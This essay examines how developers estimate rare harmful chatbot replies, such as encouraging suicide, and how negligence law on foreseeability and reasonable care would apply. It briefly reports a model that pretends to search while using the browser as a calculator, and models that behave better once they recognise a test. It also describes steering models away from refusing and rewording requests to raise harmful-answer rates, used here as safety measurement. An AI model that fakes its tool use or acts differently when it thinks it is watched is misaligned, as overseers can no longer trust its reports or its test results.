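Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by asking the same question over and over takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity as it writes, which pushes it away from refusing. They then collect k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often:

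estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum, over all harmful answers x, of p(x)/q(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write than the original counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer to a question, A with a probability of 6 in 100,000 and B with a probability of 4 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version gives A 15 percent of the time and B 5 percent of the time. Among 500 of its answers, about 75 will be A, each with a weight of 0.00006/0.15 = 0.0004, and about 25 will be B, each with a weight of 0.00004/0.05 = 0.0008. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which matches the true total. If the developer had collected 500 answers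 from the original model instead, there would have been a 95 percent chance that none were harmful.

On five small open-weight models, Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from plain sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. Two models that score the same on an ordinary test can still differ in their rare failures. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both had a 1.6 percent failure rate on a single try, but within 10,000 tries Qwen had answered 64 percent of the harmful requests at least once and Llama had answered 74 percent.

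The wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer even more. The researchers had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any tricks. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. For another, Llama's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. These were the worst of the 25 rewordings, so they show how far the probability can move, not how far it usually does. The smallest figures are also unverified, because the researchers had only 10,000 plain samples per request to check against. Still, a developer that tests only one phrasing of a question learns little about how likely the model is to give a harmful answer when people phrase it differently.

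Angell and colleagues then used measurements on 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request were almost certainly in both groups. Real users' requests are unlikely to be so similar to the tested ones.

Importance sampling also depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version gave answer B only once in 100,000 replies, a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no B. The estimate would be 40 percent too low, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is. They generated a billion answers from a very small model, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts, and searched them for simple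 patterns such as a swear word. They then chose 21 test cases, each pairing one prompt with one of seven behaviours. Each case had a known probability, from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and genuine examples of the behaviour, so they could compare the failures of various altered models with the real ones.

No method closely matched the original model's failures without a lot of compute. Altering the model's internal activity or its instructions took little compute, but the match stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. On one swearing task, the altered model produced gibberish with swear words in it. Training the model on genuine examples of the failure worked better after about a million runs, but importance sampling is supposed to avoid the computation needed to find those examples. Altered models that failed more like the original also produced more accurate probability estimates.

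Xun and colleagues got worse results for full-length answers that directly encouraged suicide. They tried two behaviours of this more complicated kind, though neither was especially rare, at between 2 and 9 answers in 10,000. Even when they explicitly instructed the model to encourage suicide, it did so in fewer than 10 percent of answers, which is good news about the model but makes the failure harder to measure.

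Researchers are working on alternatives. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They periodically check its half-written answers and devote more computation to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Other methods estimate the probability of rare events from statistics of the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, found that an assumption behind one such method tends to make rare events look more common than they are.

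All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside researcher studying a commercial chatbot usually does not.

### When the grader is wrong

No human could read this many answers, so another AI model usually grades them, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. In the example with answers A and B, each harmful answer had a weight below 0.001. Each harmless answer had a weight of about 1.25, because the unsafe version gives harmless answers less often than the original does. If the grader mislabels one of those 400 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000.

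Graders do make such mistakes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader that had agreed with human reviewers 77.9 percent of the time. That level of agreement may be adequate for comparing chatbots that fail in a third of cases, but it is useless for counting one-in-a-million failures unless people check what the grader flags. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates its rates three times, first counting only harmful answers, then adding any failure to refuse, and then adding gibberish.

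### Long conversations

The forecasting methods above were developed for single answers, but the most worrying conversations can run to hundreds of messages, and testing every possible conversation soon becomes impossible as length increases. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* explored every path through short conversations in which each turn had two possible continuations. At a depth of 11 there were 2,048 paths. At a depth of 101 there would be about 2.5 × 10^30, so the researchers sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and opening prompt. Even if all 2,500 had been safe and independent, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 830.

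Short tests can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. In an experiment from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, an AI model played the user, and 45.9 percent of the cases with an acceptable first answer had a violation within the next three exchanges. Moore and colleagues instead used real chat histories from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with their chatbot use. They replayed 589 stretches of conversation and had current models write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

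These rates describe conversations that the researchers chose because something had gone wrong in them. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusion-related behaviour in 86 percent of the replies tested for it. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50 percent. The original replies were so bad partly by chance, so a rate taken from the worst recorded conversations will be too high even for the same people and the same model.

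In principle, importance sampling could cover long conversations too. Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights of all the chatbot's replies, but they have not tested it. Multiplying many weights can let a few conversations dominate the estimate. The formula also needs a model of how users respond, and simulated users are not yet very lifelike. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real and simulated users of a customer-service chatbot. The simulated users wrote a median of 111 words, against 19 for the real ones. Their conversations were usually longer, but none went beyond eight user messages, so the test missed the longest real conversations.

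Recent tests of mental health conversations have the same weaknesses to varying degrees. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, none longer than ten turns. Concerning behaviour was most common when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations and used anonymised patterns of use from OpenAI and Anthropic to make them more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found leading models explicitly encourage suicide far less often than older ones did, but most will still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should be apparent. Because the conversations were spread over dozens of models, they can reveal only failures that occur at least once in several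 hundred conversations.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Researchers can also start from what real users have typed instead of imitating users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared how Ash, a mental health chatbot, performed on published test questions and in real conversations. Ash is made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. On the test questions about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed between 0.4 and 11.3 percent of the time, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three mentions of self-injury after which Ash gave no crisis information, a rate of 0.015 percent, and no such failure for suicide risk.

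The comparison is not quite fair, because the tests left out a second safety system that protects real users, and most real conversations don't mention suicide. Clinicians read only conversations that an AI grader had flagged and the safety system had missed, so 0.015 percent is a minimum. By the 3/n rule, the rate of suicide failures could be as high as about 1 in 6,700 even though none were found in 20,000 conversations.

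OpenAI has gone furthest in turning real conversations into forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of replay forecasts like the ones for GPT-5.6. In a replay forecast, a new model writes the next reply in old conversations and an AI grader counts the failures. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table gives the three categories closest to the harm in the running example.

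| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three categories, OpenAI would have come closer by assuming that the rates would not change. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than that assumption, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Neither approach predicted that emotional dependence would become two and a half times as common.

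The method still has advantages over older tests. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 substantial changes in rates of disallowed content from one model to the next, while OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7. Models are also less likely to recognise it as a test. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. Asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real and replayed conversations.

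The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, wrong by a factor of 21, was for the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which they should be able to fix. They excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats and the conversations of people who don't let OpenAI use their data, and people may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations.

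Replay also needs very large samples to detect rare failures. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models to forecast failures. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about eleven. They were much less accurate for failures linked to tool use and long tasks, which are rare in those conversations.

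### What a developer could know before release

Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot already has an earlier model in service. The company could pick out 10,000 crisis conversations, replay them with the new model and have clinicians check the replies that the grader flags. It should find about 100 unsafe responses, a rate of 1 percent. Applied to the 100,000 crisis conversations each week, that rate gives a forecast of 1,000 unsafe responses a week. Replaying ordinary conversations would not be enough, because one unsafe response per million conversations is too rare for this method to detect.

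Chance alone could put the forecast off by up to 20 percent. Errors in identifying the crisis conversations, changes in how people use the new model and the effects of long conversations would probably matter more. OpenAI's record suggests that a threefold error would be unsurprising, so a realistic forecast might be a range of 300 to 3,000 unsafe responses a week. For a company launching its first chatbot, with only simulated users and old public conversations as evidence, a forecast within a factor of ten would be a good result.

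A kind of failure nobody had thought of would be harder to catch. Williams and colleagues assume that their search for new problems reliably detects one only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. For a sample of 700,000 conversations, that means a rate of about 0.003 percent. At a billion conversations a week, a new kind of failure could occur more than 20,000 times a week and still go undetected in a replay of that size.

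None of these methods predicts injuries. If between one in 20,000 and one in 20 unsafe responses causes a death, 300 to 3,000 unsafe responses a week could cause anywhere from one death every 15 months to 150 a week. More testing of the chatbot's answers would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty is about what people do after reading them. However the law treats such knowledge, the company could have known before release that hundreds of people in crisis would get an unsafe response every week, but not how many of them would die.

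## Is harm foreseeable when it is almost certain but the victim is unknown?

Whether a death was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Suppose a user of a company's chatbot has been thinking about suicide for weeks. He presents his thoughts as the plot of a novel, and one night the chatbot praises the ending, in which the hero kills himself. The user then takes his own life. His family's lawyer will describe the death as what can happen when a chatbot encourages self-harm in someone in crisis. The company could have predicted that kind of event before release, along with a rough number of unsafe responses per week. The company's lawyer will describe the exact sequence of messages, including the novel and the hero, and argue that nobody could have predicted it. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result may depend on which one the court adopts.

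### How broadly courts describe the harm

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the most famous American case on foreseeability, a railway guard knocked a package out of a passenger's arms while helping him onto a train. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed a duty only to people whom its conduct foreseeably endangered, and she was not one of them (Abungu, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, 2026). Judge Andrews, who dissented, thought that the duty of care is owed to people generally and that the jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides how far liability extends.

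Under Cardozo's test, harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant does not know who will be hurt. Mrs Palsgraf needed only to belong to a group of people whom the guard's conduct visibly put at risk. Users in crisis are the most obvious group that a chatbot's bad answers about suicide might endanger, so the company is not excused by not knowing who they are. A third party would have more difficulty meeting the test, for example someone whom a user attacks because the chatbot confirmed the user's delusion about him.

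The leading case on the kind of harm that must be foreseeable is the Privy Council's *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961). The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, and hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in it, starting a fire that badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. An English rule from 1921 would still have made them pay, because the fire was a direct result of their carelessness. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, abandoned that rule. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) quotes the test that replaced it, whether the damage is "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".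 The operators did not have to pay for the fire, although they should have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

The way the harm happens usually doesn't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, the vapour exploded, and one of the boys was severely burned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. American courts have also treated injuries from unusual chains of events as foreseeable. Abungu cites *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and a New York case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander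 while workers were removing the taxi.

The extent of the injury doesn't have to be foreseeable either. Under the "thin skull" rule, a defendant who carelessly injures someone must pay for the whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. So if a chatbot company is liable for a user's injury, it can't reduce the damages by showing that a healthier person would have recovered sooner.

Courts can still disagree about how broadly to define a "kind" of harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a London council had left a rotting boat on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks, but not this accident. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and the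 boy won. The commentary to the American Law Institute's third Restatement states that no rule fixes the right level of detail, and it leaves close cases to the jury's common sense.

On these authorities, the family's lawyer has the better argument. The kind of harm is self-harm after encouragement from a chatbot, and the novel is only part of the manner in which it happened. *The Wagon Mound* would protect a company from liability for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. In 2022, a developer might have argued that delusions reinforced by a chatbot were as unexpected as the furnace oil fire in that case. That argument became very hard to make once OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania each week.

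### Knowing that someone will be hurt

Under American law, a person intends a harm if he acts in order to cause it or knows that it is substantially certain to result from his act. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down. Washington's supreme court held that he could be liable for an intentional tort if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The invented company can expect five deaths a week if it releases the chatbot, so over a year it can be surer of causing harm than the boy was.

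In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that one's conduct will harm a particular person from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity will almost certainly injure someone, without knowing whom. A factory manager who starts a machine when he can see a mechanic inside it knows he will harm that person, and most people would consider him a killer. A contractor who builds a skyscraper may know from industry figures that a worker will probably die, but if he takes proper precautions, most people would not blame him at all, and he would not be liable for negligence.

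Not knowing who the victim will be can't by itself explain the difference, because someone who poisons one bottle of medicine on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it either, and is no less guilty. But the poisoner exposes whoever buys the bottle to a very high risk, by a single act with no good purpose. The contractor is nearly certain of a death only because he adds up thousands of working days, each with a tiny risk for each worker.

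Simons thinks adding up risks in this way is a poor guide to blame, because the total depends on how much conduct one decides to count. Suppose a surgeon performs 5,000 operations in her career, each with an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 risk of death. She can be more than 99 percent sure of losing at least one patient. But it would be absurd to say she intended a death, or became careless by the thousandth operation. If each operation's benefit to the patient justified its risk, the whole series was justified too, because the benefits add up along with the risks.

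The size of a company raises the same difficulty. The hypothetical company is almost sure to cause a death in any given week, but a company with a thousandth of its users may well go a year without causing any. If a thousand of these smaller companies merged, no user would be in more danger, but the merged company would know that some of its users were going to die. It would be strange if the merger made those deaths intentional killings rather than accidents.

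Conduct is not intentional or careless merely because it is almost certain to injure someone. Carelessness depends on whether the risk was worth taking and how great a burden it would have been to reduce it. Even a well-run railway will kill people over the years, so knowing that someone will die does not show whether a railway is well run.

The third Restatement reaches much the same result, because its commentary confines the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a localised area. According to the commentary, the builder of a high-rise, a railway company and a knife manufacturer can all predict that people will be injured, but they do not intend the injuries. A federal court in Maryland had already reasoned this way in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1997). A truck driver who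 had shared a cab with a smoker for years developed lung cancer and sued the cigarette maker for battery, an intentional tort. The court held that the company would have had to know that smoke would reach a particular non-smoker, and that knowing it would reach some non-smokers was not enough.

By this standard, the hypothetical company does not intend its users' deaths, because even the 100,000 people who have a crisis conversation each week are not a small group in one place.

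A good reply to Simons is that a surgeon who performs 5,000 operations makes a new decision for each patient, whereas a company decides once to release a chatbot. All the deaths follow from that decision, so counting them together is not arbitrary. A single safeguard can also cover every user. Suppose that one costs $5 million a year, however many people use the chatbot, and prevents half the deaths. The large company would prevent 130 deaths a year, at about $38,000 each. The company with a thousandth of the users would prevent 0.13 deaths a year, at about $38 million per death. Leaving out the safeguard might be reasonable for the small company and inexcusable for the large one, even though their users run the same risk.

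This reply works as an argument about carelessness, because the total number of deaths determines how much good a safeguard would do. It does not show that the large company meant to hurt anyone, so it does not refute Simons's main point about intent.

His argument also requires each small risk to be acceptable on its own, and some may not be even when the average is. A typical conversation with the invented chatbot carries a 1 in 200 million risk of death, but a crisis conversation carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, ten thousand times higher. A company could therefore justify the risk to its average user without justifying the risk to someone who is thinking about suicide.

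### When the user or someone else commits the final act

In the most serious chatbot cases, the user takes his own life or attacks somebody after receiving a bad answer. Defendants call the user's act a superseding cause, meaning that it breaks the causal chain between their carelessness and the harm. Courts traditionally agreed about most suicides and deliberate crimes. Many American courts still start by treating suicide as the person's own independent act, but they usually make exceptions if the defendant's wrong left the person unable to control the impulse, or if the defendant had a special responsibility for him, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does.

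An intervening act does not excuse the defendant, though, if the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the London police were holding a man they knew was a suicide risk. They left the hatch in his cell door open, and he used it to hang himself. The police argued that his deliberate act had broken the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected this because a duty to guard against suicide would be worthless if the suicide broke the chain. But it halved the damages because the man shared responsibility for his death.

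The same reasoning applies to harm done by third parties. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him on the freeway forced another motorist, who had nothing to do with the contest, off the road and killed him. The Supreme Court of California held the station liable, even though the station could not have known which listeners would cause a crash or whom they would hit. The contest was careless because it risked leading young listeners to drive recklessly, so their recklessness did not excuse the station.

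Courts have been much less willing to blame the makers of songs, films and games. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. It distinguished *Weirum* partly because a recording does not interact with particular listeners or urge them on in real time. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court considered a school shooting in Kentucky by a 14-year-old who had played violent video games. Millions of people had presumably used the same products without shooting anyone, and the court thought that even if the boy was reacting to the games, his reaction was too idiosyncratic for their makers to have anticipated.

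A chatbot seems closer to the disc jockey than to the record. It answers one person in real time, based on what he has just typed. If he has told it that he wants to die, his suicide is hardly an idiosyncratic reaction to a message encouraging it. The comparison is weaker if he has kept his intentions to himself, because nothing in the conversation separates him from everyone else who asks the same question.

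A developer might rely instead on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the Supreme Court of California held that church counsellors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they were advising. The court limited that duty to relationships such as the one between a hospital and its patient. The case would help a company accused only of failing to send a suicidal user to a crisis line, but it would help less if the chatbot had encouraged the suicide, because the company would then be accused of making the user's situation worse.

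Crimes against strangers require similar distinctions. If an arsonist asks an AI system how to light a barbecue, a correct answer creates no unreasonable risk, and only he is responsible for his crime. If he has already said whose house he wants to burn down, the risk of arson is the main reason not to help him. A defendant who blamed the arsonist's later crime would then have a weak defence, although the victim may still have to show that the defendant owed them a duty in states that follow *Palsgraf* closely.

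### Unpredictable systems

Some scholars, whose arguments Abungu describes, think AI creates a deeper problem for foreseeability. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do when the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argued that developers cannot know which precautions would be enough if nobody can predict all the ways a system might cause harm. On this view, the more opaque and independent an AI system is, the harder it is to hold anyone liable for negligence.

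Abungu responds that developers chose this opacity. They could have used simpler models that people can interpret, such as decision trees, but they preferred complex neural networks because these perform better. They also chose to train systems by rewarding good results, which leaves the systems to find their own ways of achieving them. He concludes that developers should not escape liability by citing unpredictability that they engineered.

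He considers the objection that advanced AI is inherently opaque, and replies that using such systems is a choice. He is also unpersuaded by developers' spending on research into how their models work, because he thinks they treat it as secondary to performance. He answers the point that the whole industry builds its systems this way by saying that courts have often found common industry practice to be careless.

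Abungu's practical proposal concerns duty, which the judge decides. State courts differ widely on this question. Abungu says that Oregon in effect presumes foreseeability, while Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons count against it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a developer a chance to win before the case reaches a jury. In his example, an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular scheduling error. Abungu would have courts treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The jury would still consider foreseeability in detail when deciding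 breach and scope of liability, so a finding of duty would not guarantee compensation.

The proposal covers only agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, so it would not apply to an ordinary chatbot, although the reasoning could. One weakness in the reasoning is that no decision tree can hold a conversation or do what a modern agent does, so the real alternative was often not to build the product. Abungu himself says that the choices behind the risks are inseparable from the benefits. His argument is a good reason to make developers rather than victims bear the losses from surprises, but it does not show that the surprises were foreseeable.

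Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch arrive at similar rules without relying on the idea that opacity is a choice. According to Abungu, Weil wants judges to take a broad view at the scope-of-liability stage and hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Herbosch argues that a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and that negligence law needs only targeted refinements to cope with AI. Both positions are close to what courts already do in cases like *Hughes*. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident, and note that it is unclear how courts will decide which AI injuries are unforeseeable. Their caution seems justified, since two courts disagreed in *Jolley* about whether an injury involving a boat was foreseeable.

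For the failures that worry people most, however, the unpredictability of AI is less of an obstacle to foreseeing harm than this debate suggests. Insurers can't say which houses will burn down next year, but they can predict roughly how many will. Similarly, a developer may not know why its model gave one user a dangerous answer but still be able to forecast the weekly number of such answers to within a factor of about three. Opacity matters more for new kinds of failure, where *The Wagon Mound* still gives a developer a defence unless reasonable testing would have revealed the problem.

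### If every harm is foreseeable

A developer's lawyer could object that this approach makes every harm foreseeable. With a billion conversations a week, even freak accidents will happen regularly. Somebody will set fire to the kitchen while following a good recipe, and somebody else will provoke a violent spouse by taking sensible advice about their marriage. The company knows this will happen, just as it knows that some users will receive dangerous answers about suicide. If that knowledge is enough, foreseeability no longer excludes anything, and companies become insurers of everyone who uses a popular product.

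The objection is also moral. The law requires foreseeability because a person who can foresee a danger can do something about it. A company that knows only that some user will misunderstand some answer does not know what to change, short of closing the service. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argue that duties to prevent unforeseeable injuries are unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to produce extra precautions. Nearly any injury can look foreseeable after the event if it is described broadly enough, so a jury that has just heard about a death could easily decide that the company should have foreseen it.

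A judge can dismiss a case for lack of duty early, before the parties spend years exchanging documents and hiring experts. If duty is almost automatic, many more cases will reach those expensive stages, and a company that did nothing wrong may pay to settle them. The hypothetical chatbot could lead to 260 lawsuits a year over deaths it caused, and perhaps many more over deaths it did not cause.

For a popular chatbot, almost any harm is foreseeable if foreseeability means only that an event of some general type will happen to someone. But the company does not have to pay for every such event. Knife manufacturers foresee cut fingers and are not liable for them merely because they sold the knives. The victim must also show that the company was careless and that the harm came from the risk that made its conduct careless. The family with the burnt kitchen could not show carelessness, because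 there was nothing wrong with the recipe.

Abungu makes a similar reply to Esper and Keating. He points out that courts that remove foreseeability from duty still consider it under breach and scope of liability. This addresses the fear of unlimited liability better than the complaint about cost. A judge can still end a case if no reasonable jury could find carelessness, but that usually requires evidence about how the company tested its model and which safeguards it considered. Collecting this evidence is expensive for both sides.

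If a developer has measured a failure, or should have, a negligence claim is unlikely to be defeated because nobody could name the victim in advance. The developer's better defence is that it took reasonable care. It would have to show that an unsafe response in 1 percent of crisis conversations was acceptable given the burden of doing better. The jury cannot judge this solely from the fact that a death was nearly certain.

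## When is it unreasonable to leave a small risk in place?

A company that foresees an injury does not always have to prevent it. On 9 August 1947, a batsman in Cheetham, England, hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. She sued the club. According to Lord Porter's speech in the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the ball had cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch and had travelled almost 100 yards. Two people who had belonged to the club for more than 30 years thought the hit quite exceptional. But witnesses proved that balls had been hit into the road about six times in 38 years, and a neighbour who lived closer to the pitch vaguely recalled five or six balls reaching his house or yard in the last few years.

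The club won. Lord Porter accepted that it knew a ball might hit somebody, but he thought a remote possibility of injury was not enough, because otherwise nobody could safely drive a car. Lord Reid, whose speech the High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) quotes, asked whether the risk to a person on the road was so small that a reasonable man, thinking about safety, would have thought it right to do nothing. He decided it was, but he considered the case close to the borderline and would have found for Miss Stone if the risk had been anything more than extremely small.

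The judges considered how often a ball reached the road, which was six times in 38 years. They did not divide those six hits by the number of balls batsmen had faced in that time, which would have produced a tiny rate. Lord Reid thought it also mattered whether the road was a busy street or a quiet country lane. The size of the risk therefore depended on the total amount of play and on how many people were in the way. For the invented chatbot, the figure to compare with the six hits is not the rate of one unsafe response per million conversations but the total of 260 deaths a year, which is not an extremely small risk.

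The decision still protects defendants whose total risk is low. In *Lewis*, a hard cricket ball hit a woman in the eye as she walked beside a pitch in a London park. A county court judge awarded her about £17,000 because the council had not put up a sign, though a movable one would have been enough. The High Court held on appeal that the council had no duty to warn her. According to *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020), a court must consider how serious an accident might be, how likely it is and what the defendant could have done to avoid it.

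A small risk is harder to excuse if the defendant had no reason to run it. The owners of two ships at the wharf for repairs brought a second lawsuit over the oil fire in Sydney harbour, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (1966), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. This time the Privy Council concluded that a reasonable person in the crew's position would have foreseen a real, though remote, risk of fire. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Overseas Tankship Ltd. v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound 2)*, such a person would ignore a real risk only for a valid reason, such as the cost or difficulty of removing it. The crew had no such reason, since discharging the oil was a criminal offence and wasted money, so the ship's engineer should have stopped it at once.

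Suppose the invented company's staff discover a leftover line in the chatbot's instructions that makes it praise suicidal plans in one crisis conversation in 10,000, or about ten conversations a week. Deleting the line costs nothing, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the failure was rare.

### The Hand formula

Most precautions cost something, and American lawyers often compare the cost with the risk using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals court decision about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. Six barges broke loose soon after, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. She spilled her cargo of flour and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice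 the leak. Her attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and had no good excuse for his absence.

The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, because in that case the owner would have to bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He explained that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

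B < P × L.

Hand didn't put a figure on any of the three factors. He pointed out that the January days were short and that wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges, so somebody might well do the work badly. He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

P × L is the expected loss if the owner takes no precaution, so the formula as Hand wrote it assumes that the precaution would remove the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce the probability, from P₁ to P₂, and the comparison becomes

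B < (P₁ − P₂) × L.

Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, describes the test in this marginal form and includes in B any benefits that people lose because of the precaution. He also notes that, outside some product cases, judges rarely mention the formula to juries and usually ask them only whether the defendant used reasonable care under the circumstances. The formula is therefore better understood as a way to organise the evidence than as a calculation for juries to perform.

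### Costs that do not grow with the number of users

Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot could halve the deaths by spending $50 million once on better training and better detection of users in crisis. If preventing one death is valued at $10 million, preventing 130 deaths a year is worth $1.3 billion a year, so leaving out the fix would clearly be careless.

At a company with 10,000 users and the same failure rates, the fix would prevent 0.013 deaths a year, a benefit worth $130,000. At that rate, the benefits would take almost 400 years to equal the $50 million cost. If we count only the first year's benefit, the fix becomes worthwhile at about 3.8 million users.

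Scale makes this precaution obligatory only because it costs the same however many people use the system. By contrast, a company that owned every cricket ground in England would injure far more people than one club does, but it would also have to pay for a higher fence at every ground. A small chatbot company may not be entirely exempt. If it rents its model from a large developer, the developer could make the fix once for all its customers, and their combined users would count in deciding whether the developer was careless.

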